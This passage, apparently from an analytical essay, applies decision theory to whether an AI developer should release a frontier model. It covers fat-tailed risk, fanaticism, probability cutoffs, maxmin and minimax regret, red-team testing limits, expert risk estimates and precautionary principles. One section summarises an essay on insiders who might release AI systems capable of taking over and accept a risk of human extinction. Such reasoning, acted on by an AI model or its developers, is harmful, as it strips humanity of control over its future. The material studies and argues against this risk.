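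He expected critics to remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or bounding the utility function, and he replied that the answer would then depend on a bound nobody understands. He made one exception, for risks where strong prior knowledge limits the total damage. He thought such knowledge existed for genetically modified crops, because evolution has tried countless combinations of genes, and for asteroids, because astronomers know something about their orbits and past collisions. The risk from a new frontier model seems closer to climate risk as he saw it, because developers have no comparable knowledge of how much damage the model could do.

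### Replies to the theorem

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, first objects to Weitzman's utility function. It implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the probability of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks it is more realistic to treat the loss of nearly all consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

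He also doubts that the tail is fat enough for the theorem to apply. In his simplified version, the sum is finite as long as risk aversion is less than one plus the tail exponent of consumption losses. To measure that exponent, he looked at ten-year falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls above about 15 percent, he found an exponent of 4.2, so risk aversion would have to be at least 5.2 for the sum to be infinite, which he considers higher than economists normally observe.

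His evidence is weaker for the worst cases. For falls of more than 70 percent he found an exponent of about 2.4, which lowers the threshold to 3.4, within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives as usual for risk aversion. His data also come only from countries that survived their disasters, so they can't include the event that a developer would worry about most.

Nordhaus's third objection is that the theorem leaves out policy. A decision should be judged by how much it changes the risk, as in Parson's criticism of Posner, and an infinite expected loss that exists either way doesn't measure that change. Even so, Nordhaus ends by urging economists to stay alert to tail events, including "robotic enslavement".

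Pindyck agrees that an extra unit of consumption may be worth a great deal to a society near starvation, but not an infinite amount. If that value has a ceiling, its probability-weighted sum is finite under any distribution. Depending on the ceiling, a thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. He adds that the money to avoid different catastrophes comes from the same budget. A society that would pay 10 percent of GDP to avoid any one of twelve catastrophes can't pay 120 percent to avoid them all.

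Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, groups criticisms of the theorem by whether they concern its relevance to policy, its fat tails or its utility function. He shows that extended versions of the theorem withstand the first two kinds. The theorem doesn't need fat tails, because with η at 1 or more, any nonzero chance of zero consumption makes expected utility infinitely negative. Human extinction would mean zero consumption, so a developer can't avoid the problem by choosing a probability distribution with thinner tails.

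Millner accepts the criticism of the utility function. A bounded function removes the infinity, and with some bounded functions the result barely depends on the tail. But he shows that society's total utility can remain unbounded even when every individual's utility is bounded, if a few people are extremely averse to risk. He also objects that everyone in the debate treats a catastrophe as a fall in consumption for a fixed number of people, when its main effect would be to kill many of them.

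Weitzman (2011) answered his critics by saying that he cared far more about the basic ideas than the technicalities. This was a reasonable fallback. The critics are right that the infinity comes from the utility function, but a finite answer can still depend heavily on where the ceiling is set.

How much the maximum possible harm affects the price depends on the tail of the distribution. The deaths of everyone now alive amount to a loss of $114 quadrillion at the US value of a statistical life, as calculated in the previous section. The table shows the social price of a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe when harm follows the Pareto distribution up to a maximum of either that amount or 1,000 times that amount.

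| Tail exponent | No cap | Cap of $114 quadrillion | Cap 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $11 billion | $7.9 billion | $9.4 billion |
| 1.05 | $21 billion | $9.8 billion | $13 billion |
| 1 | Infinite | $13 billion | $20 billion |
| 0.8 | Infinite | $47 billion | $200 billion |

For exponents of 1 or more, the price is below the $30 billion of benefits under either cap, so the exact exponent doesn't change the decision. At 0.8, the developer should not release the model under either cap, though the choice of cap changes the price fourfold.

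These prices are based on the assumption that extinction lies on the same smooth curve as smaller disasters. With an exponent of 1, only about 1 catastrophe in 114,000 would reach the lower cap. Someone who thinks that 1 in 100 AI catastrophes would kill everyone should add that outcome separately, and it alone would raise the social price to about $1.1 trillion. For AI, the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone probably matters more than the shape of the curve for smaller disasters.

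### Fanaticism

A defender of expected value could accept that extreme outcomes dominate the decision. Philosophers call this view fanaticism. It holds that for any certain good, a tiny chance of some larger good is better. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines fanaticism to cover harms too, so that for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of a sufficiently extreme disaster is worse.

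The usual objection is a story called Pascal's mugging, from a 2009 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger asks how likely he thinks it is that the promise is true, then offers a reward large enough to make the trade worthwhile at that probability.

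If the possible harm has no upper bound, a critic can raise the expected harm of any release by claiming a larger harm. Suppose a critic says that releasing a spelling checker has a 1 in 10^20 chance of causing 10^40 dollars of harm. The expected harm is then 10^20 dollars. If the developer thinks the critic's probability is a million times too high, the critic can restore the same expected harm by claiming a harm a million times larger. The developer might answer that larger claims deserve smaller probabilities. But this keeps the expected harm from growing only if the probability falls at least as fast as the claimed harm rises, which it doesn't when the distribution of harms has a fat enough tail.

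A 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is well within the range of probabilities that engineers and insurers deal with. A developer can take it seriously without having a view about probabilities of 1 in 10^20. Anyone who accepts estimates like those in the worked example would therefore be wrong to dismiss all concern about AI catastrophe as a Pascal's mugging, as people sometimes do.

Rejecting fanaticism altogether is hard. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only another 0.1 percent, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years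 that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

Any theory of how to value gambles has to do one of these things:

- It can be reckless, and approve of the whole series of swaps.
- It can be timid, and refuse some swap even though the prize could be as large as anyone likes and the extra risk is tiny.
- It can give up transitivity, one of the four axioms behind expected utility.

The same choice arises for harms. Suppose we start with a certain loss of $10 trillion, say from a pandemic, then repeatedly make the loss ten times larger and its probability 0.1 percent lower. Each step seems to make things worse. If every step does, the certain pandemic is better than a negligible chance of something sufficiently terrible. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is, if anything, even less plausible for harms than for goods, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less after many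 others.

Another argument against timidity starts with a raffle that has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose a second raffle offers the same chance of winning, but a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99 percent of the time and 999 lives otherwise. This is surely better. Each further improvement multiplies the main prize by ten and takes one life off the lesser one. After 1,000 improvements in all, a winning ticket saves an immense number of people 99 percent of the time and nobody the remaining 1 percent. A timid theory can imply that this final raffle is no better than the first.

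*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) concludes that fanaticism is the more plausible view once the drawbacks of avoiding it are clear. In an example from Harris's *Summary* of the paper, a donor with £1,500 can either pay for mosquito nets that will probably save a life or support a project to simulate brains indefinitely, which is probably physically impossible but would be enormously valuable if it worked. A fanatic picks the simulations if the possible value is large enough.

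Wilkinson argues that someone who refuses has to accept odd results elsewhere. The better choice can then depend on events that neither option affects. If value has a ceiling, a good deed is worth less when the world is already close to that ceiling, so a person would have to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding where to give. People may also refuse to rank one gamble above another even though they already know they would endorse that ranking if they learned more.

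Russell finds neither Wilkinson's argument nor a related one by Beckstead and Thomas persuasive. He argues that the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism itself, although narrower versions support it. Philosophers have no consistent view on this question without strange consequences. A developer still has reason to avoid the fanatical view, because that view would let whoever could describe the largest possible outcome control its decisions, while the Egyptian problem would never come up.

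### Putting a ceiling on value

A ceiling is the simplest way to be timid, and it can mean two different things. One is a limit on how much a given harm matters, so that the ten-billionth death counts for less than the first. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe, and in a release decision it has the ugly implication that a new pandemic would count for almost nothing if enough people had already died in some distant disaster.

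The other limit is on the harm itself, since a release can't kill more people than exist. A developer that counts each death at full value, and counts only people now alive, gets a finite total, such as the $114 quadrillion. That total still depends on a choice to leave out future generations and any suffering worse than death. But this is a choice about whose interests count, which people can debate more usefully than the curvature of a utility function near zero.

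### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The alternative to limiting value is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Beckstead and Thomas trace the idea to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends it, calls it Nicolausian discounting. Its supporters disagree enormously about the cutoff. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 in the eighteenth century, while Monton suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion. In the worked example, where the lowest plausible estimate is 1 in 10,000, Monton's cutoff would make no difference, and Buffon's would remove the catastrophe from the calculation only if the developer accepted that lowest estimate.

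The method's result also depends on how people divide up the outcomes, so a company could reduce the social price of any risk to zero by splitting it into enough separate outcomes. Suppose the cutoff is 1 in 10,000, and the example's 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is made up of 20 equally likely routes to disaster, such as different pathogens and different attacks on power grids. Each route has a 1 in 20,000 chance, which is below the cutoff. A developer that lists the routes separately ignores them all and gets a social price of zero, while one that lists them together as "catastrophe" gets $10 billion.

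Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair, though they don't endorse it. The repaired rule ranks the outcomes and ignores the most extreme ones at each end, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. This stops the trick with lists, because the rule no longer checks each outcome's probability separately. In the Pareto example with an exponent of 1, a cutoff of one in a million removes every harm above $1,000 trillion and gives a price of $6.9 billion. Each tenfold reduction in the cutoff adds $2.3 billion. The price is therefore fairly stable, but the rule achieves this by ignoring the most extreme harms, starting with extinction.

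Both versions have trouble with repeated releases. Ten thousand releases, each with a one in a million chance of causing extinction, would together carry a risk of about 1 percent. A developer with a cutoff slightly above one in a million would ignore the risk every time. It could add the risks together before applying the cutoff, but then it would have to decide whether to count only its own releases or the whole industry's. If each company counts only its own, they may all ignore risks that add up to a total none of them would accept.

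According to a *Summary* of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen accepts that discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging but argues that it doesn't defeat longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future matter most. Weitzman objected to probability cutoffs in climate economics because he thought economists could not in good conscience set a probability to zero merely because it was small and imprecise.

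### When the imagined benefit is astronomical

An expected-value calculation can also favor release if the possible benefit is large enough. Suppose a developer believes that its model has a one in a million chance of bringing about a future full of happy people or machines, worth 10^24 dollars. The expected benefit is 10^18 dollars, which is 100,000 times the loss from a catastrophe that was certain to cause $10 trillion in harm. If the expected benefit and expected harm are both infinite, the calculation becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

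AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that some people at AI companies might reason this way. It criticizes total utilitarianism, which aims to maximize the sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings and gives humans no special weight. If AI systems could feel more pleasure than humans from the same resources, and could be far more numerous, the theory would imply giving them nearly all resources. The essay cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that considers a compromise in which such AIs receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans the rest.

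The danger the essay describes could arise even if nobody wants humans to die out. Suppose voters decide to keep humans in control of society. Utilitarians who thought this would prevent an enormous amount of future AI wellbeing might release systems capable of taking over, and accept some risk of human extinction. The essay therefore calls utilitarian influence in the industry an "insider threat" and says the government should eventually block it.

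The logical point is sound, but the evidence about people is weak. It consists mostly of personal and professional ties to the effective altruism movement and estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI would be morally superior. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

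A utilitarian can also reply, with good reason, that if the future could be astronomically valuable, losing it is the worst possible mistake and delaying it loses very little by comparison. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, calculating that a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Since nobody knows whether AI systems can feel anything, replacing humans with them might leave a universe with no wellbeing in it. Using 0.01 percent of the resources to keep humans safe would be a small sacrifice to guard against that.

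The reply works less well for someone who is sure the AIs would be happy. To that person, a future without humans could still contain nearly everything of value, and the argument for patience is more a reason to protect the AIs' future than ours. The whole decision would then depend on how confident they are about machine feelings, and the evidence on that question is very poor.

Developers can block the most extreme versions of this reasoning by applying the same limits to benefits as to harms. A developer that counts only living people when it prices extinction can't then count trillions of hypothetical minds as a reason to release. Even with the same limits, a one in a million chance of a benefit worth $114 quadrillion would add $114 billion to the case for release, more than eleven times the price of the example's catastrophe. The developer therefore also needs to require as much evidence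 for the probability of a benefit as for the probability of a harm.

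## Decision rules for unknown probabilities

In the worked example, expected value favors release if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and favors holding the model back if the chance is 1 in 100. A developer that can't tell which figure is right faces ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A roulette player faces risk without ambiguity, because anyone can count the pockets on the wheel. Tests, safety arguments and expert surveys don't narrow the developer's range of probabilities enough to settle the decision.

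### What testing can establish

Suppose each trial of a system has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, and *n* independent trials pass without one. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* clean trials, a tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that *p* is no higher than about 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes this "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude from a few uneventful operations that a technique is safe.

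AI developers rarely run that many tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. A model that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 73 percent chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 test prompts. The largest of the eight test sets in the paper has 2,100 prompts, and a perfect score on it shows only that the rate of harmful responses is probably below 1 in 701.

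These figures describe how often a prompt draws a harmful answer. The developer wants to know how often a release causes a catastrophe, so each release counts as one trial. If the industry had made 300 comparable releases without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the chance of one per release would be 1 percent, the top of the example's range. Lowering the bound to the break-even chance of 0.3 percent would take 1,000 such releases. In practice, the releases wouldn't be fully comparable, because each new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't.

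An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95 percent bounds to be conservative can backfire in later decisions, and that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting decisions. After the 300 clean releases, a statistician who started by treating every value of *p* as equally likely would put the chance that the next release causes a catastrophe at 1 in 302. The expected harm would be $33 billion, so the developer should hold the model back. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, gives 1 in 602 and $17 billion, so the developer should release it. Winkler and colleagues recommend using all the available information about the risk, which for a new model means relying on judgment.

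*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for bounding the chance that a deployed system fails in a way its testers never saw. The method counts all such failures equally, and according to the paper, it can't address a failure that is both rare and very harmful.

### When the safety argument is wrong

A developer can also argue from what it knows about the model, for example that it lacks some skill a bioweapon would require. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument of this kind gives the chance of catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall chance is

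P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a developer uses a safety argument to estimate the risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, 10 of which come from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

The chance that the argument is wrong may be higher than 1 percent. Ord and colleagues divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation, and they find mistakes common even in simple calculations. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found flaws in roughly 11 percent of statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription.

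Allowing for errors in the reasoning behind an estimate matters most when the estimate is tiny. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10^−40 that black holes from CERN's collider would destroy the Earth. Nobody's reasoning is that reliable, so the figure is a poor guide to the actual risk.

Ord and colleagues reject the objection that an error in the argument could just as well mean the risk is lower, because almost any other value is higher than an extremely low estimate. They also say that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed, which is their answer to the complaint that no argument can be free of possible error.

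The risk assumed if the developer's safety argument is wrong can reverse the release decision. Suppose the argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and reviewers think it has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the risk would be 1 percent in that case, the overall chance is about 0.11 percent and release still has positive expected value. If it would be 3 percent, the overall chance is about 0.31 percent, just above break-even. No one has data on how dangerous a model is when the argument for its safety has failed, so much of the ambiguity remains.

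### What experts estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's forecasts, collected in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1 percent and 10 percent.

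A median does not show how widely individuals disagree. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the median was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

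Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90 percent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The answers are probably similar because the models were trained on the same published surveys, so they add little independent evidence.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates from prominent people. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, gives 10 to 20 percent and says that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

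None of these figures is the chance that a single release causes a catastrophe. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent but considers the risk from present models low. Suppose a developer accepts an estimate of 10 percent for the risk this century. If 20 releases share that risk equally, each carries about 0.5 percent, and the developer in the example should hold the model back. With 1,000 releases, the share falls to about 0.01 percent, and the developer should release it. The survey questions don't cover how many releases the risk comes from or which ones.

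*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision makers have to use rough evidence whenever doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had no large statistical trials. Economists have developed several rules for making decisions with such evidence.

### Choosing by the worst estimate

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities can justify both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. People seem to avoid the bets with unknown odds, which violates the independence axiom behind expected utility.

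Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, turned this caution into a robust rule, meaning one designed to give an acceptable result across a set of plausible probabilities. The person calculates each option's expected utility under every probability in the set, then picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. In the urn, red wins a third of the time, while black might never win. "Black or yellow" wins two-thirds of the time, while "red or yellow" might win only a third of the time. Someone following the rule therefore makes both of the popular choices.

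Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced independence with two weaker axioms. Under uncertainty aversion, someone who finds two bets equally good considers a mixture of them at least as good as either one, since mixing can offset some of the uncertainty. Under certainty-independence, mixing both options with the same sure payoff doesn't change which is better. These axioms, together with conditions such as transitivity, imply that a person chooses as if following the maxmin rule.

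In the worked example, the rule needs these figures, in billions of dollars:

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Net value of release | Regret if released | Regret if held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | +29 | 0 | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | +20 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | −70 | 70 | 0 |

Releasing the model is worth minus $70 billion at worst and holding it back is worth zero, so under maxmin the developer should hold it back. If the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, holding it back costs society $20 billion.

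A weaker standard would recommend an option only if it is at least as good as the alternatives under every estimate. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls such a choice objectively rational, and treats maxmin as a subjective way of choosing when no option meets that standard. In the example, neither option meets it, because release is better under two of the estimates and worse under the third. People who disagree about the probability could therefore reject maxmin without making a factual mistake.

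The regret columns are used for a different rule, minimax regret, under which the developer picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option the developer could have chosen had it known the true probability. Releasing has a maximum regret of $70 billion and holding back has one of $29 billion, so this rule also favors holding back.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maxmin with minimax regret, though the two rules agree only in special cases. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes maximum regret as the most by which a choice can fall short of the best one. If the benefits of release were $60 billion, its worst value would be minus $40 billion, and maxmin would still favor holding back. But the maximum regret would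 be $59 billion for holding back and only $40 billion for releasing, so minimax regret would favor release. Minimax regret is therefore attractive to anyone who thinks missed benefits should count.

A drawback of minimax regret is that options nobody chooses can change the result. For instance, the example could include a riskier release with $90 billion of benefits and twice the chance of catastrophe. At the lowest probability estimate, this release would be worth $88 billion, so the maximum regret of holding back would rise to $88 billion. The riskier release would have a maximum regret of $110 billion, and the original release would now have the lowest, at $70 billion. A firm that wanted to release its model could therefore get minimax regret to favor release by proposing a reckless alternative.

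The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested mixing the best and worst cases, with a weight that reflects how cautious the person is. If *w* is the weight on the worst case, release in the example is worth

−70*w* + 29(1 − *w*)

billion dollars. This falls below zero once *w* exceeds about 29 percent. No evidence about the model can show what *w* should be, because it measures the decision maker's temperament.

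### Averaging the estimates

A developer that rejects these cautious rules could average the estimates and return to expected value, but the result depends on how it weights them. If every chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 gets equal weight, over 90 percent of the weight falls on chances above 1 in 1,000. The average chance is then 0.505 percent and the expected harm is $50.5 billion, so the developer should hold the model back. If the weight is instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only half of it falls above 1 in 1,000. The average chance is then 0.215 percent and the expected harm is $21.5 billion, so the developer should release the model.

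The logarithmic scale is more natural when people disagree by factors of ten, but that is a matter of convenience, and the choice of scale determines where $30 billion of benefits go. A defender of expected value would answer that a developer always has to act on some probability, even if it doesn't admit it. But when competent experts disagree a hundredfold, a developer has no good reason to act as if one estimate were known to be correct.

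Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the averaging but allow for caution. A person using their smooth ambiguity model:

1. calculates the expected utility of an option under each candidate probability;
2. passes each result through an increasing function φ;
3. averages the results, using a weight for how plausible each probability is.

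If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to ordinary expected value. If φ flattens as results improve, a bad result counts for more than an equally large good one, which is called smooth ambiguity aversion. As this aversion grows without limit, the rule approaches maxmin. Because the weights describe a person's beliefs and φ describes their attitude to not knowing the probabilities, two people who disagree can tell whether they differ in beliefs or in attitude.

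The example needs only a crude φ, which multiplies every expected loss by a constant before averaging it with the expected gains. Under the logarithmic weights, which favor release when losses and gains count equally, the developer should hold the model back once the constant exceeds about 2.2. A developer who thinks a dollar of expected loss matters three times as much as a dollar of expected gain should therefore not release the model.

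The economist Larry Epstein argued in 2010 that thought experiments like Ellsberg's pose a problem for the smooth model. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply defending the model, finds no paradox in them and argues that they show some of the model's strengths over maxmin. For a release decision, choosing the weights is the harder problem, because a developer that can't choose one probability may be no better at judging how plausible each of a hundred is.

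### Measuring the worst 1 percent

Financial firms often measure risk by looking at the worst outcomes. One such measure, value at risk at the 99 percent level, is the loss that a firm has only a 1 percent chance of exceeding. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the catastrophic loss lies beyond that point, so value at risk excludes it and would be the same if the harm were a thousand times larger.

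Conditional value at risk is the average loss across the worst 1 percent of outcomes. If the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, catastrophes make up one-tenth of those outcomes, and the average loss is $1 trillion. Even at a chance of 1 in 10,000, the average would be $100 billion, which is more than the $30 billion of benefits. A developer using this measure should hold the model back under every estimate in the range.

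The share of worst outcomes that the developer averages over matters as much as the probability of harm. For rare harms, averaging over only the worst 1 percent of outcomes gives a figure 100 times the expected harm. If the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, the release passes only if the developer averages over at least the worst third of outcomes. This method gives extra weight to large losses but doesn't deal with ambiguity, because the developer still has to supply a probability. If the harm has no upper bound, the average can be infinite.

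### Which probabilities to admit

Under maxmin, only the most pessimistic estimate affects the decision. Lowering the top of the range from 1 percent to just under 0.3 percent would permit the release. Adding one adviser who estimated a 2 percent chance would lower the worst value to minus $170 billion. A developer that chooses its own advisers can get either result, and it has a financial reason to prefer the one that permits release.

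Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives a unique set of probabilities from a person's preferences. It therefore describes how cautious the person already is, but doesn't show which estimates the evidence supports.

Expected value has the same weakness in a less visible form, since whoever picks the single probability decides the outcome. A range at least shows outsiders which probabilities the developer excluded. The developer can also require a reason for each estimate, such as a description of how the catastrophe could happen and which steps would have to succeed. Test results and past releases can rule out some of the high estimates, but as the rule of three shows, they will rarely rule out a chance of 1 in 200.

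### Plans that fall apart

Maxmin can also make a developer change its mind for no good reason. Suppose the developer knows that a release has a 0.25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Expected harm is $25 billion, so it plans to release. It then runs a test with two equally likely results, A and B. One means the chance is 0.5 percent and the other means it is zero, but nobody knows which is which.

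If the test result is A, the chance might be 0.5 percent, and release would be worth minus $20 billion in the worst case. The same reasoning applies if the result is B. The developer therefore holds the model back whatever the result, although it had planned to release and the test taught it nothing useful. Because it knows this in advance, it would rather skip the test even though the test is free, which is bad practice for a company that makes dangerous products.

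The developer could avoid the reversal by committing to its plan before the test. Economists have also shown that enlarging the set of probabilities can make the plan and the later decision agree. Here the developer would have to allow from the start that the chance might be 0.5 percent after either result, so it would never have planned the release. This method achieves consistency by making the developer more pessimistic, and it works only if the developer knows in advance what it will learn and when.

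### When holding back is dangerous too

Holding the model back has been the safe option so far because the worked example gives it a value of zero. But it might also carry a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, perhaps because the model would have helped to stop a pandemic. In that case, the worst value of holding back is minus $100 billion, against minus $70 billion for release, and maxmin favors release. If the highest estimate for the danger of holding back were 0.6 percent instead, the rule would favor holding back again. The decision now depends on the highest estimate in each of two ranges, and these estimates have the least evidence behind them.

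A rule based only on the worst possible outcome, regardless of its probability, couldn't determine whether to release a model, because either choice could end in a $10 trillion loss.

Defenders of worst-case reasoning can answer that the two dangers are often unequal. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty to halt work toward superintelligent AI. It lists human extinction as the consequence of wrongly continuing. For a nation that wrongly halts, it lists the risk of losing economic, military and medical benefits and falling behind countries that carry on. If that list is right, only continuing risks extinction, so worst-case reasoning still favors halting. Someone who expects a less careful rival to build the same system would object that halting risks extinction too, and no decision rule can resolve that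 dispute.

### Looking for a plan that survives

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, a method for choosing a plan when people can't agree on the odds. Analysts run a proposed plan through a computer model many times under different assumptions. They identify the conditions under which the plan fails, revise it to do better there, and repeat the process. Decision-makers then compare the revised plans and judge whether the remaining conditions for failure are plausible enough to worry about.

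In the example, release fails if the chance of catastrophe is above the break-even point of 0.3 percent, or above 0.03 percent if the harm is $100 trillion. Both figures are well within the range of plausible estimates, so plain release is not a robust plan.

The safeguard from the earlier discussion of expected value removes 80 percent of the risk. With it, release is worth at least $10 billion under every estimate in the range, before subtracting the cost of the safeguard. If the safeguard costs less than $10 billion, the developer can release the model under both maxmin and expected value, and the experts don't have to settle their disagreement.

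Even if the safeguard were free, the revised plan would fail at the highest estimate if the harm exceeded $15 trillion or if the safeguard removed less than 70 percent of the risk. Engineers can test the second condition before release by attacking the safeguard. The first will be harder to test, because analysts choose which disasters go into the model and can't use it to see how a plan would fare in a disaster they left out.

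## Precautionary rules and fixed limits on risk

Maxmin and similar rules need a set of probabilities, even if it is wide. A precautionary rule restricts an action because it might cause grave harm, before anyone has established the probability. Governments first adopted such rules for the environment, where proof that a chemical was dangerous often came after it had spread. Versions of the precautionary rule differ so much that one would let the developer in the worked example release its model and another would forbid it.

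### Weak, strong and burden-of-proof versions

The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle, which Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) quote in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A developer following this rule couldn't refuse to install a cost-effective filter merely because nobody had proved that its model could help to make a pathogen. It could still release the model and leave out any filter that wasn't cost-effective. A developer that maximizes expected value can therefore accept this rule.

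Taleb and colleagues defend a strong version of the precautionary principle, under which nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of severe harm to the public without scientific near-certainty that it is safe. A developer whose estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 lacks that near-certainty, so it would have to hold the model back.

Burden-of-proof versions of the precautionary principle specify who has to produce the evidence. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists wrote in 1998, puts the burden on whoever proposes an activity. When the evidence is too poor to settle the question, whoever has the burden loses. Suppose the limit on the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and plausible estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A developer that has to show the chance is below the limit can't do so, and neither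 can a regulator that has to show it is above the limit before stopping the release.

### When to plan for the worst

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), tried to say when strong precaution is reasonable. He started from John Rawls, who had argued that people choosing the basic rules of a society, without knowing their own place in it, should judge each option by its worst outcome. Rawls thought this made sense only in special circumstances. Gardiner turned those circumstances into conditions for precaution and added the last one here:

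1. The decision maker doesn't know the probabilities, or has good reason to distrust them.
2. It cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that it could hardly accept.
4. The outcomes it considers are realistic.

The release in the example roughly meets the condition on probabilities, since competent people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. It also meets the condition on unacceptable outcomes, if 700,000 deaths count as unacceptable. To meet the condition on realism, the developer needs a credible account of how the model could cause the catastrophe. This requirement would rule out scenarios such as a spelling checker destroying the world.

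The hardest condition to judge is whether society cares little about the gains. The $30 billion of benefits comes to less than $4 each when shared among 8 billion people, and most people could do without that. The firm's owners would care a great deal about their $10 billion, but if everyone bears the risk, the condition depends on how much everyone cares. Society would clearly care about a model that could cure a common cancer, so Gardiner's principle would not apply to it, and the developer would need some other rule.

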